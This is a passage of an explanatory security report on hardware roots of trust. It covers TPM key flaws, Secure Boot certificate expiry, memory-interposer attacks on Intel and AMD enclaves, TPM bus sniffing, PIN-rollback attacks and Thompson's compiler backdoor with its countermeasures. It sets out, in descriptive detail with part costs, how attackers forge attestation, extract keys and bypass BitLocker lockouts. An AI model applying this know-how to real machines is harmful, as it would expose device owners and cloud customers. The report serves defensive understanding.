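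AMD released corrected firmware to computer makers between May and August 2026, and each maker then had to prepare its own update. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026) says that TPM updates are infrequent and difficult to roll out to many machines. It therefore tells enrolment servers how to protect themselves from TPMs that may still have the flaws:

- To guard against false keys, a server can have the TPM sign a statement about the attestation key. The statement gives two names for the key, which are identical only if the TPM does not hold it, so the server rejects any statement in which they match.
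- To avoid the timing leak, a server can use an endorsement key based on elliptic curves instead of RSA. TPMs for PCs have had to support elliptic curves since 2015.
- If a TPM has only an RSA endorsement key, the server can set a deadline. The attack needs about one decryption for each bit it recovers. A TPM that takes 100 milliseconds per decryption can do 1,000 of them in 100 seconds, which yields less than half of a 2,048-bit message.

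A server can also check that a TPM has the fix by sending a challenge with a new label that older firmware does not recognise. Newer TPMs may support *firmware-limited keys*, where a separate part of the chip, such as its bootloader, certifies a new endorsement key after each firmware update. If the TPM allows someone to reinstall the old firmware, the group advises repeating the check. Servers should also re-examine attestation keys enrolled before the fix, since some could be false.

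### Weak keys and leaked keys

An anchor can run exactly the code its maker intended and still fail because an attacker can work out its private key. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. The public key contains their product, and anyone who can recover the primes from it can calculate the private key. Infineon, a German chip maker, used a shortcut to generate primes quickly on its security chips, some of which were TPMs. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) described the consequences, known as ROCA, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*.

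Infineon's primes all had this form:

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is a fixed product of small primes, and only *k* and *a* are random. Suppose M is 2·3·5·7 = 210. An ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12. The product of two such primes also leaves one of those 12 remainders, so anyone can recognise a suspicious key from its public half. Infineon's much larger M restricts the primes so severely that an attacker can try the possible remainders and use a method Don Coppersmith published in 1996 to find the rest of the prime. The team estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 141 years on one processor core, and an attacker can divide the work among thousands of cores.

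An attacker who recovered a TPM's weak attestation key could sign quotes on any computer without using the TPM. Infineon's corrected firmware generated sound keys but did not strengthen existing ones, so owners had to replace those keys and everything that depended on them. Estonia had issued about 760,000 identity cards with the flaw. It suspended their certificates in November 2017 and moved cardholders to elliptic-curve keys, which the same chips could generate safely.

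A sound key can also leak while the chip uses it. In the signature method ECDSA, the signer picks a new secret number *k* for each signature and calculates:

s = (h + d·r) / k mod n

The private key is *d*, and *h* is the hash of the message. The number *r* comes from *k* and is public, as are *s* and *n*. Anyone who learns *k* can find *d*, because *h* + *rd* and *sk* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. In a toy example with *n* = 23, *h* = 9, *r* = 4 and *s* = 12, an attacker who learns that *k* is 5 knows that 9 + 4*d* and 60 leave the same remainder when divided by 23. The only possible *d* below 23 is 7.

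*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2020) found that an Intel firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics chip both signed faster when *k* was small. A fast signature reveals only that *k* begins with some zeros, but the team could calculate *d* by combining many of them. They needed about 1,300 signatures from the Intel TPM and fewer than 40,000 from the STMicroelectronics chip. Over a network, they also recovered the private key of a server for encrypted connections by timing 45,000 of its responses. An attacker who recovered an attestation key this way could forge that TPM's quotes. Intel issued corrected firmware, and the team found that a new version of the STMicroelectronics chip resisted the attack. As with ROCA, any key stolen before the fix remains compromised.

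The STMicroelectronics chip and some chips with the ROCA flaw had passed evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. The Trusted Computing Group names expert evaluation as one reason to trust an anchor. Evaluation is still a reason for trust, but a weaker one after these two failures.

In PKfail, which the security company Binarly described in 2024, the keys were sound, but companies handled them carelessly. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that the *platform key*, at the top of secure boot's key hierarchy, usually belongs to the computer's manufacturer. It controls the *key enrolment keys*, which control the lists of accepted and revoked signatures. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to many computer makers, included a sample platform key for testing, in a certificate marked "DO NOT TRUST".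 The makers were supposed to replace it, but hundreds of models went on sale with such test keys. Someone had also published the private half of one test key, protected by a four-character password, in a public code repository.

An attacker who has that private key and control of an affected computer's operating system can add their own key to the accepted list. The computer will then run the attacker's bootloader and still report that secure boot is on. Measured boot gives some protection, because changing the list also changes PCR 7, and a verifier that checks this register can detect the change. The manufacturer can repair the computer with a firmware update that installs a new platform key, but only if it still supports the model and the owner installs the update.

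### Why old boot software is hard to revoke

Secure boot keeps accepting a flawed bootloader until someone revokes it, and criminals have exploited the delay. *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023), by Smolár of the security company ESET, analyses malware that brought its own copy of an old Windows boot manager. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in that program more than a year earlier but had not revoked the old copies, so the malware could start even on a fully updated computer.

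Revocation can also stop legitimate owners from starting their computers. Installation discs, recovery drives and network boot servers may all use the old boot manager. Microsoft therefore had no immediate plan to revoke its 2011 Windows certificate automatically, according to an answer in a Microsoft question-and-answer session. Organisations can revoke it themselves after updating everything they start computers from.

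A boot ROM cannot be repaired in this way. The factory builds its contents into the chip's circuits, so malware cannot change them. If the maker could update the ROM, something else would have to check the update, and that component would be the real root of trust. Later firmware can sometimes work around a ROM flaw, as AMD's corrected microcode check does, but an attacker who can make the ROM start older firmware avoids the workaround. In that case, raising the firmware's version number helps only if the ROM still keeps the newer version's secrets from the older firmware.

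### Replacing Microsoft's 2011 certificates

Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates expired in 2026, although nobody had stolen the keys behind them. Replacing them meant changing what the firmware accepts on most Windows computers. Notebookcheck reported the expiry dates, and Microsoft described the replacements.

| 2011 certificate | Expired in 2026 | What it signs | 2023 replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
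| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June | Changes to the accepted and revoked lists | Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2023 |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June | Other companies' bootloaders and option ROMs | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 for bootloaders, Microsoft Option ROM CA 2023 for option ROMs |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October | The Windows bootloader | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

Splitting one certificate into two allows a computer to accept other companies' graphics or network drivers without also accepting their bootloaders.

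Microsoft began distributing the new certificates through Windows Update in January. *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (Microsoft, 2026) said that most computers would receive them automatically. But Microsoft does not control the whole hierarchy. A new key enrolment key normally has to be authorised with the platform key, which the computer's manufacturer holds, and the manufacturer's firmware has to store the new certificates correctly.

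As an earlier section described, the April update prompted some owners for their BitLocker recovery key. In July, Clubic's *Microsoft reconnaît un problème avec les nouveaux certificats Secure Boot* (2026) reported that Microsoft had suspended the new Secure Boot certificates on some Windows 11 computers with incompatible firmware. Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, added that some older computers might never get them because their manufacturers no longer provided firmware updates.

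When the Windows bootloader's certificate expired on 19 October, most computers kept working as before, according to Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026). Secure boot did not start rejecting programs signed under the old certificates. Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, explains that computers without the 2023 certificates still start but no longer receive security fixes for the software that runs before Windows. They also miss new entries on the revoked list. Their protection will therefore weaken gradually as people find flaws in boot software that these computers still accept. Microsoft says owners can still install the new certificates after the old ones expire.

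Replacing the certificates avoided mass failures at start-up but did not remove the old boot managers. Microsoft cannot issue new software under an expired certificate, but computers can still accept software it signed before the expiry. A computer with the 2023 certificates therefore accepts software signed under either those or the 2011 certificate until its owner revokes the 2011 certificate.

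### The algorithms that anchors depend on

A mathematical weakness would be harder to repair than a bad key, because it would affect every key of the same type. Most anchors use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, together with a hash function:

| Use | Algorithms | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Signing AMD's attestation reports | ECDSA on the P-384 curve, with SHA-384 | Asad and colleagues |
| Checking firmware on AMD's Milan security processor | RSA signatures, with a SHA-384 hash of AMD's public key in the boot ROM | Shen and Qin |
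| TPM endorsement keys | RSA-2048, three US government elliptic curves, or the Chinese curve SM2 | Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0* (2024) |

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in the use of 1,024-bit RSA keys, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. That key length is already obsolete, and the findings do not extend to the 2,048-bit keys in TPM certificates. They would matter more for an old device whose boot ROM accepts 1,024-bit signatures, because its owner cannot change the ROM.

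On 5 December, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

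The statement does not show which anchors, if any, are exposed. A practical attack on elliptic-curve signatures could let someone forge AMD's reports, while a weakness in an encryption method that only websites use would not affect them. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). That is reassuring for RSA endorsement keys, but it does not establish whether the elliptic-curve keys are safe.

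### The move to post-quantum signatures

A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the private key from any RSA or elliptic-curve public key. It would have much less effect on hash functions such as SHA-384. Many chips store only the hash of a public key in their ROM or fuses, but this does not protect them. The full public key is in the flash chip next to the firmware, so an attacker could use it to calculate the private key and sign malicious firmware. The chip would accept that firmware because the public key, and therefore its hash, would be unchanged.

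Future computers that can forge today's signatures are an urgent problem because hardware lasts so long. A server or industrial controller on sale now may still be running when such a computer exists, and its boot ROM will still accept the signatures it was built to accept. Using such a computer to forge quotes from today would not fool a verifier that requires a fresh nonce.

In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its main post-quantum standards, including ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys. Version 185 of the TPM specification added both. The Trusted Computing Group compares the coming change to the repair of the RSA timing flaw, in which a verifier uses a TPM's old endorsement key to enrol a new one of a different type. This is safe only if owners do it before anyone can break the old key. The new signatures are also much larger, which is a burden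 for small chips on slow connections. A common version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 3,309 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for ECDSA on the P-384 curve.

TPM chips are further behind than the specification in adopting post-quantum cryptography. Infineon's OPTIGA TPM SLB 9672, released in 2022, checks its own firmware updates with XMSS, a signature method built entirely from hashes. An XMSS signer must never use the same one-time key twice, which is practical for firmware because a manufacturer signs few enough updates to keep track of the keys. The chip's endorsement and attestation keys still use RSA or elliptic curves, so an attacker with a capable quantum computer could forge its quotes, though its update process might remain secure. The Swiss company SEALSQ has developed a security chip that runs ML-KEM and ML-DSA and planned to offer a TPM based on it in 2026.

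A TPM maker may be able to add new algorithms through a firmware update if the chip has enough memory and speed. The maker would also need a safe way to certify a new endorsement key for a chip that has already left the factory. A boot ROM that can check only RSA signatures can never check an ML-DSA or XMSS signature, so the machine's owner would have to replace the processor.

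## Do the anchors hold against someone who has the machine in hand?

A technician in a data centre, or a thief with a stolen laptop, can open the case and reach the wires between the chips. The processor enforces its isolation rules inside its own chip, but most of the data in an enclave or confidential virtual machine sits in separate memory modules, where only encryption protects it. Four attacks published in 2025 and 2026 got around that encryption with an *interposer*, a small circuit placed between the processor and a memory module to observe or alter the traffic. TPMs have a similar weakness, because either their secrets or their stored data travel over exposed wires.

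### What server enclaves gave up

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, traces the problem to the move from PCs to servers. Intel's SGX for PCs protected up to 512 megabytes of memory, but the server version had to support about 1 terabyte, roughly 2,000 times as much. The PC version kept a counter and a checksum for each small block of memory. A tree of further checksums covered these, and the top of the tree never left the processor. The processor could therefore detect altered data (*integrity*) and old data that someone had put back (*freshness*, or replay protection). But a single memory access could require several more to check the tree, and the tree grows with the memory, so Intel left it out of the server version. Neither TDX nor AMD's SEV-SNP provides freshness.

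Without counters, the encryption also became *deterministic*. Intel's server processors use a method called AES-XTS, in which the ciphertext (the encrypted data) depends only on the key, the address and the data. Writing the same data to the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose the hospital's records program keeps a note in memory of whether a nurse may open a patient's file. The ciphertexts here are made up:

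| Write | Address | Data | Ciphertext in the memory module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | yes | 5C |
| 2 | 100 | no | E1 |
| 3 | 100 | yes | 5C |
| 4 | 200 | yes | 97 |

Someone watching the wires cannot decrypt 5C, but can see that write 3 restored the value from write 1. If they know the nurse had access at first, they know she has it again. When data has only a few possible values, an attacker can build a dictionary that matches each ciphertext to its value. The dictionary works for only one address, since "yes" encrypts differently at address 200.

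The same table shows why freshness matters. If an attacker stops write 2 from reaching the module, the module still holds 5C. The processor decrypts this to "yes", so the nurse can still open the file after the hospital has withdrawn her access. Mixing a random number into each encryption would hide the repetition, but an old ciphertext stored with its old random number would still decrypt correctly. To detect stale data, the processor needs a record of the latest version in a place the attacker cannot reach.

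### Four attacks on server memory

In all four attacks, the attacker controls the server's operating system or hypervisor and installs an interposer. The newest servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of parts | What the interposer does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Reads ciphertext | Forged SGX quotes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects memory accesses | Read and changed SGX memory; falsified SEV-SNP attestation |
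| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads ciphertext | Forged SGX and TDX quotes; took keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes | Forged a TDX launch measurement |

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used a dictionary of ciphertexts to recover an SGX attestation key. It took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, whose blockchain depends on such hardware. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is an enclave or a confidential virtual machine.) Quotes forged with the key passed Intel's verification library. The team used one to join a test version of the Secret Network blockchain and received a secret meant only for genuine enclaves.

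Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes two different addresses point to the same place in memory, so an attacker can move ciphertext between regions that the processor is supposed to keep apart. An earlier attack, BadRAM, created such duplicate addresses by making a memory module report a false size. Firmware can check for duplicates at startup, but Battering RAM creates them after those checks have finished (Keysight, 2025). It was also the cheapest of the four attacks.

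### A stolen key from an up-to-date machine

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extended WireTap's method to DDR5 memory, so it also works against what the SecurityWeek report calls the "latest TEE offerings by Intel and AMD". Earlier work had put the equipment cost of this kind of attack at about $170,000. They spent under $1,000 on second-hand equipment that hobbyists could use.

Their main target was the provisioning certification enclave, which certifies the attestation keys on Intel servers. The enclave signs with ECDSA, so anyone who learns the secret number *k* used in one signature can calculate the private key. The signing program splits *k* into short pieces and, for each piece, fetches an entry from a table it has prepared.

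In the previous section's toy example, *k* was 5, which is 0101 in binary. A program that handles two bits at a time would split this into 01 and 01, and fetch entry 1 twice from a table of four. An attacker who recognises the ciphertext for entry 1 both times can reassemble 5 and then calculate the private key, 7. The real attack needed only one signature, even though the real numbers are much longer.

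With the stolen provisioning certification key, the team could certify its own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX quote on any computer. The machine the key came from had all of Intel's security updates, so verifiers gave the forged quotes the highest status, "UpToDate". In one test, a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements passed verification with that status. Raising the required security version number does not help, because the attack does not depend on an outdated component.

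The forged quotes also undermined the attestation of graphics processors, which relies on the main processor's quote as evidence that the software reporting on the GPU can be trusted. Once the team could forge that quote, it passed off an NVIDIA report from a different computer as its own, without having to break NVIDIA's chip. It then ran a chatbot interface and a programming notebook without any protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

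Protecting Intel's special enclaves would not be enough to stop this kind of attack. The team also took a private key directly from Secret Network's enclave and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, it recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running in a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's signing code takes the same time whatever the secret number is, which defeats timing attacks like TPM-FAIL but does not hide repeated ciphertexts. AMD added a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but an interposer reads the ciphertext from the wires.

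### A false measurement with a genuine signature

TEE.fail could only read memory traffic, and only with the memory slowed down. DDR5 also blocks the address trick that Battering RAM used. DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, works at full speed and drops chosen writes without the processor detecting it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the parts at $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. The attacker needs brief physical access once, to install the device, and can do the rest through software.

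DDRop took control of a TDX *page table*, the list of the physical memory that a virtual machine may use. Intel's TDX module normally fills a new page table with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the table keeps whatever the attacker had left in that part of memory. If the attacker chose those contents suitably, their own virtual machine can reach any memory address in the server.

The attacker can then overwrite that virtual machine's launch measurement with the measurement of a legitimate one. When the virtual machine requests evidence, the TDX module reports the false measurement and the server signs it. A customer would accept a virtual machine with a backdoor as the program they had approved. In TEE.fail, the attacker must steal a key before forging evidence, whereas here the genuine hardware produces the false evidence. A list of approved processors therefore does not help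 if an insider has fitted DDRop to a server whose processor is on the list.

In TDX's default mode, the attacker can corrupt the control data of another customer's virtual machine, but without that machine's key cannot choose what the corrupted data will decrypt to. One bit of that data controls debugging, so each attempt has an even chance of switching debugging on. The host can then copy the victim's memory in readable form and restore the original control data, which leaves the victim's attestation unchanged. TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode prevents one virtual machine from tampering with data encrypted under another's key. It does not prevent the forged measurement, because that attack changes data belonging to the attacker's own virtual machine.

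*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes DDRop as the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data. De Meulemeester and colleagues could also interfere with virtual machines on AMD's processors, but they describe forging attestation evidence only on Intel's.

### Listening to a TPM, or making it fail

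A thief with a stolen laptop has more time than a technician in a data centre. If the laptop has a discrete TPM and its owner uses BitLocker without a PIN, the thief can switch it on and read the disk key from the bus, because the TPM releases the key as usual and sends it to the processor unencrypted. Denis Andzakovic, a security researcher, published an account of this attack in 2019. In 2024 another researcher, Thomas Roth, did it on an older Lenovo laptop in 43 seconds, with a device that cost less than $10. The exposed bus also permits reset attacks like the one Kauer carried out with a piece of wire.

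A start-up PIN prevents the simplest version of this, because the TPM does not release the key until someone enters the PIN. The TPM specification also lets software encrypt its traffic to and from the chip, but BitLocker did not do this on the laptops in these demonstrations.

Firmware TPMs avoid the problem because they run inside the main processor's package, where a thief cannot easily attach a probe. But an attacker can still interfere with the power supply. In a *voltage fault* attack, a brief drop in voltage makes a chip miscalculate and, for example, accept a signature it should reject. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling et al., 2023) describes how the researchers used this attack to run their own code on AMD's security processor. They needed two to three hours with the laptop and about $200 of equipment.

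The attackers obtained the secret that encrypts the firmware TPM's stored data from the security processor, which gave them everything the TPM held. They could then decrypt sealed keys without the TPM, regardless of the PCR values. A PIN protected the disk only if it was long enough to resist guessing, because the TPM could no longer limit the number of guesses.

### Turning back the count of wrong PINs

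Windows Hello, the sign-in system in Windows, accepts four-digit PINs because the TPM limits guessing. The TPM locks after 32 wrong guesses and then, according to Microsoft, allows one more every ten minutes. A firmware TPM stores its encrypted count of wrong guesses on the computer's flash chip, so a thief who copied the chip's contents before guessing could restore them after each round to reset the count.

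Some flash chips therefore contain a *replay-protected monotonic counter*, which is meant only to increase. Suppose the counter and the TPM's stored data both show 41 when the thief makes the copy. After a wrong guess, both should show 42. If the thief then restores the old copy, the data shows 41 but the counter shows 42, so the processor rejects the data as stale. The flash chip signs the counter's value with a key it shares with the processor, so that nobody can substitute another number in transit.

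Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, found two ways around this check:

- AMD's processors tell the flash chip to increase the counter but do not check that it did. An interposer can block the instruction and return a false confirmation. The counter then stays at 41 and matches the old copy.
- Flash chips from Winbond, a leading maker, reveal the signing key after a voltage fault. An interposer with that key can report 41, with a valid signature, whatever the real counter shows.

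They used the first method to search for a Windows Hello PIN on an HP laptop and the second to search for a BitLocker start-up PIN on a Framework laptop with an Intel processor. Both attacks require the thief to remove the flash chip from the circuit board and connect it through an interposer, which the team built around a $5 microcontroller. The table gives the longest time a search could take, and the average search would take half as long.

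| PIN | Possible PINs | With the lockout | With rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Hello, 4 digits | 10,000 | 69 days | 40 hours |
| Windows Hello, 6 digits | 1,000,000 | 19 years | 168 days |
| BitLocker, 6 digits | 1,000,000 | 19 years | 20 days |
| BitLocker, 8 digits | 100,000,000 | 1,903 years | 6 years |

The figures with the lockout assume ten minutes for each PIN, so 10,000 PINs take 100,000 minutes, or 69 days. Rollback avoids the lockout delay, so the figures with rollback use the speeds that the team measured, 4.14 guesses a minute for Windows Hello and 34.1 for BitLocker. BitLocker is faster to attack because Windows Hello allows only five guesses before a restart, while BitLocker relies on the TPM's limit of 32. In each demonstration, the team tried 236 PINs, stopped at the correct one, and calculated the time for the full range. On several of the test machines, the TPM allowed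 one guess every two hours instead of every ten minutes, which would raise the 69 days to 833.

The attack did not require an interposer on two of the nine computers the team tested. Both were AMD desktops without the special counter, and they accepted an old copy of the flash chip's contents. The other seven, including every Intel machine without the counter, detected the old copy and discarded the TPM's data. Intel's security processor apparently has another way to detect stale data.

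The counter, meant to make firmware TPMs safer, makes part of their security depend on exposed wires again. It also makes repairs harder. When a faulty voltage destroyed the flash chip in the team's Framework laptop, they could not replace it because the processor accepted only the old chip's key. Framework told them that its repair process replaces the whole mainboard.

### Are physical attacks the maker's problem?

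Intel and AMD responded to the memory attacks by pointing to the limits of their promises. Intel's *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks for Intel Confidential Computing* (2025) says that its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against someone with physical access. Intel had published the same limits in 2021, and it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. Its *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also says that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigation. AMD gave the same reply in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about an attack that requires access to the motherboard.

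AMD listed BadRAM as a flaw, with a severity of 5.3 out of 10. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* explains that an attacker who controls the operating system might not need to touch the machine if a memory module leaves its settings unprotected. The makers therefore don't count an attack as a flaw if it requires someone to open the server.

The researchers object that customers buy confidential computing precisely so that they do not have to trust the company that holds the server. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, likewise describes it as a way to keep the cloud provider from seeing what a customer computes. De Meulemeester and colleagues list who could get the brief access that DDRop requires: data-centre staff and contractors, anyone who handles the hardware during delivery, and authorities who can compel a provider to open a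 machine.

Chuang and colleagues find the gap widest in blockchain networks that anyone may join. An operator there may be a stranger with a server at home, who needs only a valid quote to join. These networks had dismissed physical attacks as requiring an expensive laboratory, but the parts cost less than $1,000. Adding operators makes a network safer if they all run the same calculation, since one honest operator can expose a false result, but weaker if they all hold the same secret, as in Secret Network, since any one of them can reveal it.

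Intel did disclose the limitation. But a customer can't tell from an ordinary quote whether Intel's assumption holds, and the attacks let someone outside a guarded building produce a quote that looks the same as one produced inside it.

The risk is smaller for customers of a large cloud provider. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. An intruder would have to get an interposer past all of these and fit it to the right server. Secret legal orders are a greater concern in the essay, since they can forbid a provider from telling its customers about them. It quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that the technology's purpose is to make compelled disclosure "technically too expensive". DDRop weakens that argument, because its parts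 are cheap and a technician with permission to open the server can install it in minutes.

PC makers have to treat physical attacks as in scope, because people encrypt laptops in case they are stolen, and the standard for replay-protected counters assumes an attacker who has the device. Microsoft nevertheless rated the PIN attack as moderate and not in need of an immediate fix, although it agreed to raise the recommended minimum for Windows Hello PINs to six digits.

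### Repairs that need new silicon

Neither Intel nor AMD can add freshness checks to processors already in servers. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption hardware. Future processors would need encryption whose output differs each time the same data is written, and a way to detect stale data across a terabyte of memory without slowing memory access too much. Chuang and colleagues call this an open research problem.

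Until then, programmers can combine a secret with a fresh random number before storing it, so that repeated values do not produce repeated ciphertexts. This protects only the programs that do it and does not stop DDRop. Intel's cryptographic integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM and limits what DDRop can do to other customers. The remaining defence is to accept only servers in guarded buildings, using the endorsements and lists of processors described earlier.

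More of the TPM problems can be fixed without new chips. AMD could fix its unchecked counter with a firmware update, if it also stops attackers from reinstalling the old firmware. By November 2026 it had acknowledged the report but had not promised a fix. Winbond would have to redesign its flash chips to stop the key leak, and was considering this. Werling and colleagues suggest that Intel could avoid the affected chips' counters by returning to its older protection against stale data. Owners can choose longer PINs without waiting for these companies. A long passphrase with letters is safer still, because it also resists guessing after an attack like faulTPM.

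AMD is adding protection against physical tampering to the back of its chips, according to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026). The protection appears to be for its programmable Versal chips, not the EPYC processors in servers. Even on a server processor, a shield around the chip would not stop someone from fitting an interposer to the memory beside it.

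## Can anyone but the maker check the chip and its firmware?

Customers who wait for processors with better memory encryption will still have to trust Intel or AMD about what those processors contain. Firmware is easier for an outsider to check than a chip, provided its source code is public. An auditor can rebuild the firmware from source and compare hashes, as an earlier section described, but this assumes that the compiler adds nothing.

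### A backdoor that leaves no trace in the source code

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed how that assumption can fail. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, used a compiler for the programming language C that was itself a C program. Each version of such a compiler compiles the next, so a backdoor in one binary can pass to its successors. He planted one as follows:

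1. He changed the compiler's source code so that it recognised the Unix login program and compiled it incorrectly. The resulting login program accepted the user's real password and also one that Thompson knew.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second change. The compiler now also recognised its own source code, and inserted both changes whenever it compiled itself.
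3. He compiled the altered source with the normal compiler and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He restored the original source code.

The source code of both programs was now clean, but anyone who recompiled either with the official compiler got a binary with the backdoor.

Thompson used a harmless example to explain how a binary can preserve something its source no longer contains. In C, \v stands for the vertical tab character, whose code number is 11. To add \v to a compiler, someone writes the number 11 in its source once and compiles it. They can then replace the 11 with \v, because the new binary already translates \v to 11. Every later binary inherits the number even though it no longer appears in the source.

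Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force review of Multics, an earlier operating system. He warned that such a backdoor could also be in other tools, or in a processor's microcode, where it would be "almost impossible to detect".

### Compiling the compiler twice

*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a test for this attack, based on an idea by Henry Spencer. Suppose an auditor doubts compiler A and has its binary, its published source code and a different compiler, T.

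| Step | Source code | Compiler that the auditor runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's source | T | Binary B1 |
| 2 | A's source | B1 | Binary B2 |
| 3 | None | None | The auditor compares B2 with A's binary, bit by bit |

B1 will not match A's binary, because two compilers rarely translate a program into the same instructions. But if neither T nor A has been tampered with, B1 and A's binary do the same job. They therefore produce identical output from the same source, and B2 matches A's binary exactly. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, its binary includes the extra code and B2 does not, so the two don't match.

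The table assumes that A's makers compiled A with itself. If they used an older version or another compiler, the auditor compiles that compiler's source in step 1 instead. The compiler must also give the same output every time it compiles the same source. Auditors should first try to recreate A's binary by the makers' own method, since poor records of the original build often make this fail even without tampering.

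The test relies on T having no backdoor that affects this compilation. The operating system and the comparison program must also be free of such backdoors. T can be slow, or even contain backdoors that affect other programs. The auditor can choose T after the attacker has acted, write a new compiler, or repeat the test with several compilers. If the auditor uses several, an attacker would have to have subverted all of them in a matching way to avoid detection.

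Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that he had deliberately corrupted. The test caught the corruption. A successful test shows that the source matches the binary, so the auditor still has to look for malicious code but can do so by reading the source.

Other developers have used the method on GNU Mes, a small C compiler. They built it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got identical binaries. Wheeler considers this useful but limited evidence, because the three systems shared many components.

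Tools other than compilers can also carry such a backdoor. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) altered a tool that processes programs after compilation. It was one of about twenty prebuilt programs from which the Linux distribution NixOS built everything else. The team then built a graphical installer from unmodified source code. Everything compiled, and no functional test failed. Of the 3,791 programs in the installer that a user can run from the command line, 3,790 printed the team's test message. The exception was Firefox, whose build skips the altered tool.

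Double-compiling doesn't detect this attack because the auditor changes the compiler but uses the same altered tool throughout. Reproducible builds don't detect it either if everyone starts from the same prebuilt programs, because each person reproduces the same backdoor.

### Growing a toolchain from 357 bytes

*Bootstrappable builds* attack the problem by reducing the ready-made programs to something a person can read. Janneke Nieuwenhuizen (2023), in *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, describes how Guix, another Linux distribution, got its starting program down to 357 bytes. This program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes, ignoring any comments between them. A person can check each byte by hand against the processor's manual. The rest of the toolchain grows from it:

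1. Hex0 builds a series of slightly more capable tools, ending with M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C.
2. M2-Planet compiles GNU Mes, which has about 5,000 lines of simple C and comes with its own C compiler.
3. Mes compiles TinyCC, a small but more complete C compiler.
4. TinyCC compiles an old version of GCC, which leads to newer ones.

When Guix adopted the method, more than 22,000 software packages were built up from those 357 bytes. But Guix still managed the builds with a ready-made program of 25 megabytes, more than 70,000 times the size of the seed, and ran them on an existing Linux kernel. The makers of standard tools also keep adding requirements that lengthen the chain. For example, compiling GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013.

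NixOS followed with the bootstrap described in Jansen (2025), *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*. A complete installation took about 17 hours on a virtual machine with 12 processor cores. The bootstrap worked only on x86 processors, the type found in most PCs, and the compiler for the Rust language still came from a ready-made binary. According to Nieuwenhuizen (2026), *Please review the draft for January's report*, a full-source bootstrap became part of NixOS's standard build environment on 28 January 2026. It replaces the kind of starting set that Malka and colleagues tampered with in an earlier version of NixOS.

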